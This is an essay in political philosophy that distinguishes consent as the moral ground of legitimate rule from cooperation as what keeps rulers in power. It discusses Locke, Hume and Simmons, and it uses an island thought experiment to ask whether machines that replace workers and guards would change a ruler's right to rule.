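# Consent of the Governed: What Makes Rule Legitimate, What Keeps Rulers in Power, and Which of the Two AI Could Change

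## Two meanings of "consent of the governed"

"Consent of the governed" usually means that a government has a right to rule only if the people under it have agreed to its rule. The phrase comes from political philosophy and from the founding documents of several modern states. Its best-known use is in the *Declaration of Independence* of 1776, when thirteen British colonies in North America broke with the Crown. The Declaration describes governments as "deriving their just powers from the consent of the governed" (National Archives transcription).

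People also use the phrase to mean something different, that rulers depend on other people's help. Somebody has to collect the taxes, guard the palace and grow the food, and a ruler will fall if enough people stop helping. Borretti uses the phrase this way in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an essay on artificial intelligence, when predicting that people whose work machines have taken over will have "no way to physically withdraw the consent of the governed". The word "physically" shows that the consent he means is labour, which workers can physically withdraw, and not permission.

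So "consent of the governed" can be a moral claim about what gives a government the right to rule, or a causal claim about what keeps it in power. The word "just" in "just powers" puts the Declaration on the moral side. Its signers complained that George III was ruling without the colonists' agreement, taxing them "without our Consent" and bringing in foreign mercenaries. They did not argue that he would lose power as a result. They also conceded that "mankind are more disposed to suffer, while evils are sufferable", meaning that people often go on obeying governments they have every right to abolish. If consent meant only obedience, those people would be consenting and would have no complaint. At the end the signers declare that the colonies "are, and of Right ought to be" independent, and only the first of those claims depended on who won the war.

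Civic education mostly uses the phrase in its moral sense. Democracy Web's *Consent of the Governed*, a teaching text, gives China as an example of a country without consent. The Communist Party took power by force in 1949, has never held a free election, used troops to put down the 1989 protests, and still rules. In the causal sense, the example would be a contradiction, because a government with nobody's cooperation could not have stayed in power this long.

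### The basic terms

Legitimacy is the moral right to rule. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, the philosopher A. John Simmons says a legitimate state has the right to make law for the people in its territory, within tolerable moral limits, and to enforce that law with threats and penalties. On the dominant view, it also has a claim to their obedience. Simmons illustrates the difference between these rights with a zookeeper, who may well have a right to use force on the animals but has no claim to their obedience.

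Political obligation is the subject's side of the same relation. It is a moral duty to obey the law because it is the law of one's state. Fear of a fine is a reason to obey, but not a moral one. Someone who refrains from murder because murder is wrong is not thereby fulfilling a political obligation, since the duty not to murder would hold without any law. Political obligation only adds a further reason in such cases. When the law forbids something otherwise innocent, such as putting up a garden shed without a permit, political obligation is the only moral reason to comply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains. Most theorists think other moral reasons can outweigh this duty.

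Legitimacy and political obligation usually occur together, and the classic consent theorists derived both from a single act, but one can exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* gives the example of an army that occupies a country after a just war. The army may have good moral grounds for coercing the inhabitants, even though they owe it no obedience and may even be right to try to escape. Some philosophers call this legitimacy too, but it is a much weaker claim than a right to rule with a matching duty to obey.

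A ruler has de facto authority when it succeeds in getting its commands obeyed and keeping order, whether or not it has a right to do so. Many legal philosophers, following H. L. A. Hart, add that some important group, such as the officials, must think the ruler has that right. Thomas Hobbes and John Austin required only that the ruler's commands be backed by sanctions and that most people obey them. Their definition separates right from power better because it leaves open why people obey.

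That leaves believed legitimacy, which means that people think a ruler has the right to rule. Social scientists after Max Weber often call this simply "legitimacy" because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes, Weber thought conduct was more stable when it rested on faith in an order than on self-interest or habit. Simmons objects to treating the belief as if it were the right. A state could then acquire a right to rule by indoctrinating its subjects, and a brainwashed prisoner who came to feel the obligations his tormentors insisted on would really have them. A school of political realists doubts that the line between belief and right is quite this sharp, but Simmons's objection is hard to answer if the belief is supposed to be enough by itself. The belief does much to strengthen de facto authority, whether or not it is true, because people who think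 a ruler has the right to command obey with less prodding.

### Consent and cooperation: four differences

Authorising consent is a free act by which a person gives another a right to rule and takes on a duty to obey. (David Estlund's "normative consent" is a different idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains, if refusing consent would be wrong, the refusal has no effect and the person still has a duty to obey.) Cooperation is any work, service or obedience that helps a ruler to rule, whatever the motive, including fear. A ruler who would lose power if enough people stopped cooperating is causally dependent on them. Those people have leverage, which is power over the ruler that comes from being able to withhold something the ruler needs.

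According to Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the central claim of consent theory is that nobody has a duty to support a political power without having personally consented to it. A woman's neighbours cannot consent for her by majority vote unless she has agreed to let the majority decide, and her great-grandparents could not have consented for her, since she was in no position to authorise them. This makes the theory very demanding. Its classic exponents held that a government is either legitimate or not, so a single refusal would make it illegitimate, and even the people who had consented would owe it nothing. Simmons finds this implausible. He mentions an obvious solution, that a government could be legitimate towards those who consented and not towards the rest, but knows of no classic theorist who adopted it.

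When consent means cooperation, one person's refusal usually has little effect. The effect depends on how many people refuse and what posts they hold. Borretti remarks that if all the world's podcasters went on strike, nothing would happen, whereas in France, where services make up about 80% of the economy, strikes in the other 20% can still paralyse the country. A dock worker has the same standing as a podcaster to give or refuse consent, but far more leverage.

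The acts also differ in kind. According to *Consent* (1998), also by Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, binding consent, even when tacit, requires an adequate grasp of the facts and an intention to consent and thereby alter existing moral relations. Simmons's standard example is a board meeting at which Chairman Jones announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The silence counts as consent because everyone knows that this is the moment to object, how to do it, and when the chance has passed. A member who has dozed off has not consented, though his silence lets the meeting proceed just the same. Cooperation likewise works without any particular intention behind it. A clerk who stamps tax forms helps the government collect revenue even if he has no opinion of the government.

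Consent and cooperation also have different effects. On Simmons's definition, to consent is to give someone a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act, and to take on an obligation not to interfere. This changes rights and obligations even if nothing physical happens, whereas cooperation changes what a ruler is able to do. In one of Simmons's cases, a man promises to help a friend commit a murder. The promise creates no obligation, because nobody can bind himself to do that, but if he turns up with a car anyway, his help still contributes to the killing. Conversely, taxpayers who freely gave a government the right to tax them and now refuse to pay reduce its income without removing that right.

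The two meanings differ most under duress. If Chairman Jones had invited objectors to signal by lopping off an arm at the elbow, the board's silence would show nothing about whether it consented. Simmons is unsure whether to call coerced consent "not really consent" or "genuine but nonbinding", but thinks the choice makes no difference, because coerced consent creates no obligation either way. He would also rule out agreements obtained through undue influence, exploitation or unfair bargaining advantage. But a ruler can still use labour that people give out of fear. The signers of the Declaration accused the king of forcing captured Americans "to bear Arms against their Country". The Crown had the use of these men even though they had authorised nothing.

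Consent given under duress may sometimes be valid. Soldiers who promise on the battlefield to lay down their arms in return for their lives are choosing under a terrible threat, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we do not think such promises invalid. Hobbes went further and counted submission to a conqueror as consent. Margaret Gilbert, a contemporary philosopher, argues that coerced agreements can create genuine obligations, though of a kind she distinguishes from moral requirements. Few philosophers follow either of them in political cases, but the battlefield promise suggests that "duress voids consent" is too simple a rule. Perhaps it matters who makes the threat and whether they have any right to make it. Even so, if anything binds the soldier, it is his promise and not the help he gives the enemy, since a soldier who drops his rifle and runs helps them about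 as much without promising anything.

### An island of 1,000 people

Imagine an island with 1,000 adult inhabitants, plus a ruler. To stay in power, the ruler needs 300 workers in the fields and harbour, and 60 guards. With fewer of either, the government collapses. How much leverage this gives the islanders depends on who can replace whom. If anyone can do any job, the government survives 640 refusals and collapses at the 641st. If only 60 islanders can handle the weapons, it collapses when one of them refuses to serve. Later the ruler acquires machines that farm, load ships and shoot, and no longer needs any of the islanders to stay in power.

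Whether anyone authorised the ruler is a separate matter. In one history of the island, each of the 1,000 people heard the terms, could refuse without penalty, and agreed. In the other, the ruler landed with gunmen and nobody agreed to anything. We assume that consent is the test of legitimacy and that the ruler keeps to any agreed terms.

| | Ruler needs 360 islanders | Ruler needs nobody |
|---|---|---|
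| **All 1,000 freely agreed** | The ruler has a right to rule, and mass refusal would end the government | The ruler still has a right to rule, and mass refusal would achieve nothing |
| **Nobody agreed** | The ruler has no right to rule, and 360 people keep the government going out of fear or for pay | The ruler has no right to rule, and mass refusal would achieve nothing |

The easiest case to accept is a ruler who depends on the islanders without their authorisation. Gunmen do not gain a right to command people by needing them to bring in the harvest. Slaveholders depended heavily on the people they enslaved, and nobody now takes that as evidence of a right.

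It is harder to accept that a ruler could have the people's authorisation without needing their cooperation, and this is the more interesting case. When the machines arrive, the islanders lose the power to bring the government down. But they did agree to its rule, and their agreement does not lapse because the ruler stops needing them, just as a patient's permission to operate does not lapse because the surgeon becomes rich and no longer needs the fee. The ruler would lose the right to rule if the islanders had agreed only on condition that the guards would always be islanders, or if the ruler had hidden the machines while they were deciding. In the first case the right fails because a condition was broken, and in the second because the islanders were deceived.

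The ruler who neither has the islanders' authorisation nor needs them was already a usurper before the machines took away their means of removing him. The colonists of 1776 faced a partial version of this, since the king had hired foreign troops and did not have to rely only on his own subjects to fight the war.

This shows only that neither fact implies the other. The islanders with no leverage may still have excellent reasons to fear how they will be treated, which the table does not cover. Consent may also be insufficient, since many consent theorists hold that a state must be minimally just as well. And some theories of legitimacy or obligation do give moral weight to whether the ruler needs the ruled, or whether the ruled can refuse. Such a theory supplies a bridge premise, a moral claim that links "the ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation" to a conclusion about legitimacy or obligation.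 For example, if rule is legitimate only where the governed could end it, the authorised ruler with the machines loses the right to rule. That conclusion does not follow from the machines alone, so the premise needs its own defence.

### Standard and fulfilment

A standard of legitimacy is an account of what would make rule rightful, and fulfilment is whether a given government meets it. Simmons accepts that express consent creates political obligations but thinks very few people have ever given it. Philosophical anarchists like him conclude that existing states mostly lack the right to rule that they claim. A standard that almost no government meets may still be correct, because the number of governments that meet it is not a moral argument against it. A critic can make a moral argument by objecting that the standard's verdicts are too strange to believe. Simmons himself makes that sort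 of objection to the theory that a legitimate government must originate in a contract between ruler and ruled, calling it foolish to condemn even a perfect government for lacking one.

Suppose that 20 people on the island come of age each year and nobody asks for their agreement. After ten years, 200 adults have never consented, and the government falls well short of a standard it once fully met, though no new technology has played any part. If the ruler then starts asking, with an armed machine standing beside the table, the next 20 will agree, but their agreement will be worthless. If the ruler instead uses the machines to ask every islander a clear question each year, in private and with no penalty for saying no, the government might regain the consent it had lost. Technology can therefore change how fully a government meets the standard of consent, in either direction, but neither case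 shows whether consent was the right standard to begin with.

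## Locke's view that only consent gives a right to rule

*Second Treatise of Government*, by the English philosopher John Locke, contains the classic argument that only consent makes rule rightful. It appeared in 1690, soon after a revolution had put William III on the throne. Locke was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, who held that kings inherit an absolute authority God first gave to Adam. Locke saw that once Filmer was refuted, people might conclude that all government rests on force and that the strongest wins, unless someone could identify another source of the right to rule.

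### From natural freedom to consent

Locke defines political power as a right to make laws, backed by penalties up to death, for the public good. A gang that everyone obeys has de facto authority, but not political power in this sense. He looks for the source of this right by imagining people in a "state of nature", with no common authority over them. They are subject to the law of nature, a moral law that reason can discover, which forbids harming others in their life, health, liberty or possessions. They are free within the limits of that law, and equal in that power and jurisdiction are mutual, "no one having more than another". Being stronger than his neighbour therefore gives a man no authority over him.

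If nobody has authority over anyone else by nature, Locke concludes in section 95, nobody can become subject to another's political power "without his own consent". People have good reasons to consent, because the state of nature has no settled law, no impartial judge and often no power to carry out a just sentence. But these reasons do not take the place of consent. A group may set up a government without asking its neighbours' permission, because the neighbours keep all the liberty they had before and the group gains no authority over them.

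Each person must agree to join a political society, but after that the majority decides. Locke's first argument for majority rule is weak. He says that a single body has to move one way, and so must go where "the greater force" carries it, but this seems to explain how a body moves rather than why the larger number should have a right over the smaller. His second argument is better. An agreement to form a society would mean nothing if each member were bound only by the decisions he liked, and members cannot expect to agree unanimously, since illness and business keep some away from assemblies and those who do come disagree. People who unite therefore accept majority rule, unless they have expressly agreed on a higher number, so the majority's authority comes from each member's own consent.

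Consent also has limits. Locke argues in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* that nobody can give away more power than he has. Nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, so nobody can give that power to a master or a king. Even if all 1,000 islanders agreed to let their ruler kill them at will, the ruler would still have no right to do it.

### Express and tacit consent

A father cannot consent for his son, so each generation has to consent for itself. Locke thinks people overlook this because they come of age one at a time. He then has to explain what counts as consent, since most people never declare it.

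Express consent is an actual promise to join, and makes a person a full member of the society. Tacit consent requires much less. In section 119 Locke says that anyone who possesses or uses any part of a government's territory consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or merely travels freely on the highway. He reasons that the original members put both themselves and their land under the government's jurisdiction, so anyone who uses the land later does so on condition of obeying that government.

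Tacit consent also binds people less than express consent. Landowners who have given only tacit consent are obliged to obey only while they enjoy the land, so they may sell it and join another commonwealth, or help found a new one on unoccupied land. Locke adds in section 122 that living quietly under a country's laws does not make anyone a member. Foreigners who spend their whole lives there have to obey, but they would become members only by "positive engagement, and express promise".

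Most natives have made no express promise either, which is awkward for Locke because his own test puts them in the same position as resident foreigners. Their obligation to obey therefore depends on tacit consent, a notion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he seems to stretch too far. Under the rule that made the board's silence count as consent, a traveller on the highway has not consented to anything, because he does not know that anyone is asking him. Hume famously replied that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by declining to jump into the sea. These objections weaken the claim that most people have consented, but not the claim that no one has a right to rule them without their consent.

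### Government as a trust

The people who form a society then give a government power in trust, meaning that it must use the power for a particular purpose and for their benefit. Locke infers that rulers forfeit the power when they plainly neglect or oppose that purpose, and that it then returns to the people, who may place it elsewhere. His examples of breach include invading the people's property, stopping the legislature from meeting and using public money and offices to corrupt its members. He writes that "the people shall be judge" of whether a ruler has broken the trust, because whoever appoints a deputy must be able to dismiss him. He expects the people to put up with great mistakes and many bad laws before they dismiss a ruler, because they are "more disposed to suffer" than to resist, a phrase that reappears in the Declaration of Independence.

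Short of such a breach, a member cannot take his consent back. In section 121, Locke describes someone who has expressly consented as "perpetually and indispensably obliged" to remain a subject, unless the government dissolves or a public act cuts him off from the society. A breach of trust is one way a government dissolves. Even then, power returns to the community rather than to each individual, as long as the society itself survives.

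Locke's theory therefore does not include the popular idea that people can "withdraw consent" by stopping work. Full members of a society cannot cancel a government's right to rule by striking if it has kept its trust, or restore that right by continuing to work if it has broken it.

### Conquest and the robber with a dagger

Chapter 16 of the Treatise deals with rulers who have power but no authorisation. Locke complains that many people have mistaken "the force of arms for the consent of the people" and so count conquest among the origins of government. In his view, conquest no more sets up a government than knocking down a house builds a new one. Conquest may remove the old government, but only the people's consent can establish a new one.

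Locke imagines a robber who breaks into his house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him seal deeds handing over his estate. The deeds give the robber no right to the estate, and an unjust conqueror has no more right to what he takes by force. The conqueror's crown and many followers if anything make the offence worse, though they also help him escape punishment. Locke says that great robbers punish little ones but are themselves honoured, because they are too strong for the courts and hold the power that should be used to punish them.

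Locke argues that a promise extorted by force, without right, does not bind, so an unjust conqueror gains no right to rule by making the defeated people agree at swordpoint. He also points out that anyone who cites their agreement in the conqueror's defence concedes that he needs their consent. A man who takes a horse by force must return it, and the owner may retake it. In the same way, a man who extorts a promise must release the victim from it, and if he will not, the victim may release himself. Besides, the duty to keep promises comes from the law of nature, and a breach of that law cannot create a duty under it. The promise does not become binding because the victim spoke the words himself, just as a traveller who hands over his purse with a pistol at his chest has not made a gift of it.

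The words "without right" may help settle whether the soldier who promises on the battlefield to lay down his arms is bound by that promise. Locke allows that a lawful conqueror and his captive can end the state of war between them by making a compact, in which the conqueror accepts limits on his power and the captive agrees to obey. So the soldier's promise might bind him, but only if his captor was fighting a just war.

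Locke argues that even a just conqueror gains little right to rule. He gets no power over the soldiers who fought beside him, and Locke mocks writers who base absolute monarchy on conquest for forgetting that the conqueror had officers and soldiers. He has the power of life and death over enemies who took part in the unjust war, but no power over people who stayed out of it, or over anyone's children. He may take reparations, but he can hardly take the country itself, because war seldom destroys more than a year or two of produce, and even five years' produce is worth far less than permanent ownership of the land. If he claims to be master only because the defeated cannot dispute it, Locke says, his title is only what "bare force gives to the stronger over the weaker", and by that reasoning the strongest would have a right to whatever he chose to seize.

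### Rights that outlast the means to use them

The courts may refuse the robbery victim justice, or he may be crippled or left with no money to sue. Then, Locke says, he can only be patient, but his son or grandson may bring the claim when able, until the family recovers its right. A conquered people have no court on earth to go to, so they may "appeal to heaven", which in practice means taking up arms and leaving the judgment to God. They may repeat the appeal until they succeed.

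Locke gives the example of the Greek Christians, whose ancestors had fallen under Turkish rule some two centuries earlier. He says they may justly throw it off "whenever they have an opportunity to do it". They have this right even while they have no opportunity to use it, and they don't forfeit it by cooperating in the meantime. Hezekiah, king of Judah, had probably done homage and paid tribute to the Assyrians for years before he rebelled, and Locke thinks his rebellion was no offence. A usurper gains a right to rule only when the people are free to consent and have actually done so.

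People can have a right to resist even when resisting would be unwise. Locke observes that a few oppressed men have every right to defend themselves but will seldom start a fight in which "they are sure to perish". He also thinks that telling people they may look after their liberty once their chains are on, when they can no longer do so, is "rather mockery than relief", so he gives them a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. Leverage matters to Locke because people who lose it are less safe, but their loss does not strengthen the ruler's right to rule.

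### Simmons on justification and legitimacy

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) gives the Lockean view a modern form by separating two questions that he thinks most contemporary philosophers treat as one. The first is whether the state is justified, meaning that some realisable type of state is morally acceptable and better than any feasible life without a state. Anarchists who reject this say that no state could be justified. The second is whether a particular state is legitimate towards a particular person, which depends on what has actually happened between them.

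Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient and charitable, offer excellent policies, and be a good thing to have, but it has no right to enrol someone who never signed up and bill her. Giving people benefits they didn't ask for doesn't usually bring a right to direct them either. However, consent to an immoral arrangement does not bind, so a state has to be justified before anyone's consent can make it legitimate.

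On this account, a state can be legitimate towards some of its subjects and not others. Simmons only mentioned this possibility in 1979, but here he builds it into the theory. If 700 of the 1,000 islanders freely authorised the ruler, the ruler has a right to rule those 700 but not the other 300.

Kant disagreed with Locke. He held that nobody's rights are secure in the state of nature, so everyone has a duty to enter civil society and obey its laws, whether or not they have agreed to. Simmons replies that someone who openly declines to join an already secure society, but respects its members' rights, does them little harm and is less of a threat to them than a wicked fellow member or a foreign state. This works for an isolated refuser, but less well if half the population refused and each judged his own disputes. Simmons's other reply, which does not depend on how many people refuse, is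 that even if everyone has a duty to enter some civil society, Kant has not shown why it must be the one that happens to claim the land they live on.

Living in a territory does not amount to consent either. States claim nearly all the habitable land in the world, so almost none of the unoccupied land to which Locke's landowner could move is left. A state is also entitled to tell people to accept its rule or leave only if it already has a right over the land. Simmons asks where that right could come from, if not from authority over the people who use the land. Locke answered that the original owners had agreed to it, but few existing states could show such a history. Residence therefore cannot make up for the lack of express consent, and most existing states lack legitimacy over most of their subjects.

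### A ruler who needs nobody

On this view, acquiring the machines neither gives the island's ruler a right to rule nor takes one away. For a ruler whom nobody authorised, they are just a more effective means of coercion. Locke says that even a man who rightfully owned a whole country would not for that reason have a right to seize his poor neighbour's cottage and garden.

The ruler's earlier need for the islanders gave no right to rule them either. Simmons concludes that a state has no right to force unwilling people to keep it going, even if it would fail if they merely declined to take part. Conversely, a state can be legitimate towards people who give it no support, for example because they were deceived or a disaster overwhelmed them.

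Locke understood that a ruler who needs his subjects has a reason to protect them. He says an absolute monarch protects his subjects from one another much as an owner protects animals that "labour and drudge only for his pleasure and advantage", out of love for himself and the profit they bring. Such protection might well end when the profit did. Even while it lasted, it did not amount to respect for anyone's rights, and it gave the monarch no right to rule.

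However, it can matter why the ruler acquired the machines that let him need nobody. Locke holds that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person. An authorised ruler who built the machines to escape all correction would therefore break the trust, perhaps before using any of them. The islanders would have to infer his purpose from a series of actions. Locke compares people in this position to passengers whose captain keeps steering for Algiers, where they can expect slavery, and returns to that course whenever winds or leaks have forced him off it. A ruler who bought the same machines to spare the islanders dangerous work, and went on governing by the agreed laws, would not break the trust, because he would not be trying to take away their liberty.

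### Does this make nearly every government illegitimate?

An obvious objection to Locke's standard is that it condemns almost every government in history, including decent democracies. A contributor to a symposium on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians raises a similar worry about another philosopher, Michael Huemer. The contributor says that a standard is surely too demanding if states fail it merely for being human creations run by human beings, and that calling them illegitimate would then not be very interesting. This form of the objection does not apply to Locke's standard, because a state run by human beings could meet it by asking people for their consent and leaving alone those who refused, though states have not done so.

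Simmons uses his distinction to answer the broader objection. A state can be illegitimate without being bad or being one that people should overthrow. A just democracy and a tyranny may both lack a right to rule someone who never consented, but only the democracy is worth having. On the version he prefers, people have moral reasons not to undermine a just state, and usually to support it. Whoever governs them, they also have natural duties not to harm others and to do their share for the helpless. But they have no special duty to their own state simply because it is just. A general duty to promote justice gives a citizen no more reason to pay taxes at home than to send the money to a needier just state abroad, though someone who has benefited substantially from her own state may owe it something for that.

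This answers the charge that the theory cannot tell good governments from bad ones, but the theory's conclusions are still hard to accept. Simmons says that states may demand from unwilling inhabitants only what one person could demand of another if there were no states. A police officer may therefore stop an assault, since anyone may. It is much harder to see how an elected government could tax a resident to build a concert hall if she never agreed to its rule, even if nearly all her neighbours had voted for the hall. Anyone who is confident that the government may tax her for this has a reason to doubt that consent is the right standard.

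## Hume's separation of how rule begins from why it binds

For Locke, consent explains both how a lawful government begins and why its subjects have to obey it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume explains the two separately in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He grants that rule began with something like consent, but argues that people today have to obey for a different reason.

Hume was writing about the two British parties of his day, the Tories, who traced government to God, and the Whigs, who traced it to a contract with the people. He says both are right, though not in the sense they intend. In his view, for instance, God gave kings their power only in the sense that he gave pirates theirs, since providence covers everything that happens.

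### Equal strength and the first rulers

Hume begins by observing that people are nearly equal in bodily strength, and even in mental powers until education sets them apart. One man's natural force "consists only in the vigour of his limbs" and his courage, so he could never have made a multitude obey him. The first people to come under anyone's authority must therefore have accepted it willingly, because they saw the advantages of peace and order. Hume infers this from an equality we can still observe, so he needs no document to prove it.

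Hume imagines a chieftain who gained influence in wartime and ruled "more by persuasion than command". Nobody promised him general obedience, an idea Hume thinks would have been beyond them. They followed him on particular occasions, found this useful, did so more often, and gradually settled into a habitual, "voluntary, and therefore precarious, acquiescence". "Precarious" then meant dependent on someone else's pleasure. The chieftain led as long as the others chose to follow, and could not compel them if they stopped. Hume calls this consent, but it is mostly causal dependence. It falls short of authorising consent because nobody gave the chieftain a standing right to command.

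Hume had been closer to Locke on this point in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the source of allegiance*, he supposes that people would have chosen their first magistrates and promised to obey them, so that the duty of obedience was "at first grafted on the obligation of promises". He adds that the duty soon became binding without depending on a promise.

Kings have armies, of course, and can force multitudes to obey. Hume's answer is that the force of fleets and armies is "plainly political, and derived from authority". A general is no stronger than any of his men, and has an army only because they already obey him. Armies therefore cannot explain how authority began, though they do explain how a few people can seize it later. Hume says that a bold man at the head of a faction can often subdue a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters. He stops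 his enemies from assembling or learning how many they are. Even his own agents may want him gone, but none of them knows that the others do, and Hume thinks this ignorance is all that protects him. On the island, all 60 guards might hate the ruler and go on serving, each afraid that the other 59 would turn on him. The ruler would depend on their cooperation without having the consent of a single one. ("Force is always on the side of the governed", Hume wrote in another essay, which Cahiers pour l'Analyse's *David Hume* summarises.)

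All of this concerns physical force, and a machine army would change how much of it one person could have. Someone whose machines fight on command could subdue a multitude without persuading anybody, because his force would not come from authority over people who could refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the social effects of AI, points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and that AI could replace them. The ruler would then have no guards who might discover that they all wanted him gone. Hume's premise about equal strength would be false of such a society, and so would his conclusion that nobody could rule it at first without its people's consent. But Hume never bases anyone's present duty to obey on that premise.

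### Why the early consent binds nobody now

Hume accepts that people long ago joined together by agreement. He says the agreement has no authority today, because it is so old and "a thousand changes of government and princes" have wiped it out. It could not bind later generations anyway unless fathers could consent for their children, which Locke also denied.

Hume says almost all existing governments began in conquest or usurpation, not agreement. Even in the revolution that put William III on the throne, a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million. Hume doesn't doubt that most of the ten million accepted the result willingly, but the choice wasn't theirs, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit. In democratic Athens, if we count women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of the people who had to obey a law had voted for it.

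Defenders of the contract therefore have to find consent in the present, and the obvious candidate is Locke's idea that people consent by living in a country. Hume asks whether a poor peasant or artisan is free to leave when he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. He compares such a person to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left it.

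A course handout from Pomona College (2024) uses Hume's own *Treatise* to object to this argument. Hume says there that a badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon must keep his promise. The patient has no more choice than the man on the ship, but he does make a promise. His case shows that a promise can still bind someone who had no alternative. But when someone has no alternative to staying where he is, it is unreasonable to treat his staying as a promise.

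Another of Hume's arguments applies even to people who could easily leave. We can infer consent from someone's conduct only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice, and people born under an established government generally think they owe it obedience from birth. A rich London merchant who speaks French and owns a house in Paris could leave tomorrow, but if he believes he was born the king's subject, he doesn't consent to the king's rule by staying.

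Hume thinks the best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its ruler and laws. Yet rulers rely on the foreigner's allegiance less than on that of natives, who never chose to live there. In the *Treatise* he gives the case of a rebel who takes up arms as soon as he comes of age. The rebel has had no time to consent, even tacitly, but Hume says nobody has ever offered this as an excuse, and the law punishes him like any other traitor. These examples are weaker than the merchant's because they show only what governments expect and punish, and a Lockean can reply that governments are wrong to do so.

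### The usurper and the restored prince

Hume's best argument uses two cases. In the first, a usurper banishes the lawful prince and rules for ten or a dozen years. His troops are so disciplined and his garrisons so well placed that nobody rebels or even complains, though the people "in their hearts abhor his treason". Hume asks whether they have tacitly consented to his rule merely because they had to live under it, and plainly expects us to say no. In the second, the prince returns with an army raised abroad, and the people welcome him with joy. Hume says the prince's title cannot rest on their consent, because they accept him as already their sovereign by birth and never imagine that they are making him sovereign.

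The people live under the prince just as they lived under the usurper, so if their conduct amounts to tacit consent now, it did then too. A record of what they did each day would not show which ruler they detested. Perfect obedience may even be worse evidence of consent than imperfect obedience, because where garrisons prevent any murmur, people will be silent whatever they think. The silence of Chairman Jones's board would also be no evidence of consent if he had posted a guard behind each chair.

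The people accept the prince gladly, and they think they are recognising a right he already has. Their joy therefore does not authorise him, since authorising a ruler means giving him a right he would otherwise lack. A tenant may likewise pay his rent cheerfully without supposing that his payments made the landlord the owner. Hume thinks conquerors gain willing subjects in the same way, but more slowly. At first people obey a new royal family from fear and necessity. Later they obey willingly, because they believe that long possession, rather than their own consent, has given the family a title to rule.

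Locke could accept much of this. He too denied that people consent to a usurper while they are not free to refuse him. He would add that the crowd is mistaken about birth, and that the prince has no right to rule until the people give him one. The cases are stronger evidence against Locke's claim that anyone who travels on a country's highways consents to its laws, since the usurper's subjects travelled on them too. Hume relies on custom and general opinion, rather than these cases, to argue that the prince really had a right by birth.

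### Hume's own reason for obeying

Hume says people must obey government "because society could not otherwise subsist". He divides moral duties into two kinds. Some, such as loving one's children or pitying the unfortunate, come from natural instinct. People recognise the others only when they see that society would collapse if everyone neglected them. This second kind includes respecting property, keeping promises, and allegiance, his word for political obligation. He argues that people's first instincts are to do as they like or to dominate others, but experience teaches them that society needs magistrates, whose authority "must soon fall into contempt" unless people obey them exactly.

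This gives Hume an argument against the contract that does not depend on history. If someone says we must obey because we promised, Hume asks why we must keep promises. He thinks the only good answer is that people could not otherwise trade with or rely on one another. But people also could not live together without laws and judges, and that need explains the duty to obey directly, so the promise adds nothing to the explanation.

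This argument has a gap. The usefulness of promises binds people only to promises they have made. It does not oblige anyone to pay a useful tradesman she never hired. A Lockean could likewise say that the usefulness of government helps explain why consent binds people who have given it, but does not put anyone else under a duty.

Hume also has to explain why people owe obedience to their own ruler instead of a better one. He thinks they would quarrel endlessly if each picked a ruler by judging the public interest, so they need a simpler rule based on custom. In *Of the objects of allegiance*, he lists five sources of title: long possession, present possession, conquest, succession and positive law. He accepts that by this rule even the strongest may have a right to rule "when not opposed by any other title". The banished prince's title opposes that of the usurper with the garrisons. If the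 prince's family had died out, Hume's theory might have given the usurper a right to rule, though still not because his subjects had consented.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume thinks a government stays legitimate as long as it maintains better conditions than people would have without it. He allows people to rebel against a cruel tyranny but not for small improvements, because the upheaval would defeat the purpose of having a government.

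### Is consent rare or unnecessary?

Hume concedes to Locke that popular consent, where it exists, is "surely the best and most sacred of any" foundation of government. He claims only that it has very seldom existed, so "some other foundation of government must also be admitted".

Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, replies that the rarity of consent does not show that authority must have another basis, because a standard that few states meet may still be the only one. Dietrich is right about the inference. If an inspector finds that hardly anyone on a train has a ticket, he need not conclude that something else must entitle people to travel.

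Hume's conclusion also requires the premise that most people under ordinary governments have a duty to obey. If they have the duty and have not consented, the duty must come from something else. Hume thinks the premise is secure because nearly everyone believes it, and he holds that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions. Some critics say that he has therefore explained only why people feel bound. Sagar, in *The State Without Sovereignty*, calls this a serious mistake and reads Hume as having a real theory of obligation, one that changes what we should expect philosophy to provide. But the appeal to opinion will not persuade philosophical anarchists such as Simmons and Dietrich, who deny that most people have such a duty. The dispute depends on whether we are more confident that ordinary citizens have a duty to obey or that nobody can acquire one without consenting.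 A reader who was sure that the elected government may tax the resident for its concert hall is already close to Hume's view.

Dietrich also objects that an interest is not an obligation. Someone may have an excellent reason to sign a contract, but she owes nothing until she signs it. This objection overlooks that Hume appeals to everyone's need for general obedience, not just to each person's own advantage. But Hume must still explain why one person has to obey when her disobedience would do no harm, or even some good. Later utilitarians have tried to explain this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that even their most sophisticated attempts have failed.

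Dietrich thinks that states could make consent less rare by formally asking citizens whether they accept membership and letting those who refuse emigrate, secede or live without a state in an area set aside for them. These reforms would answer Hume's complaints about the peasant and the ship, but not his argument that promises add nothing to the explanation of allegiance, which Dietrich mentions only in a footnote.

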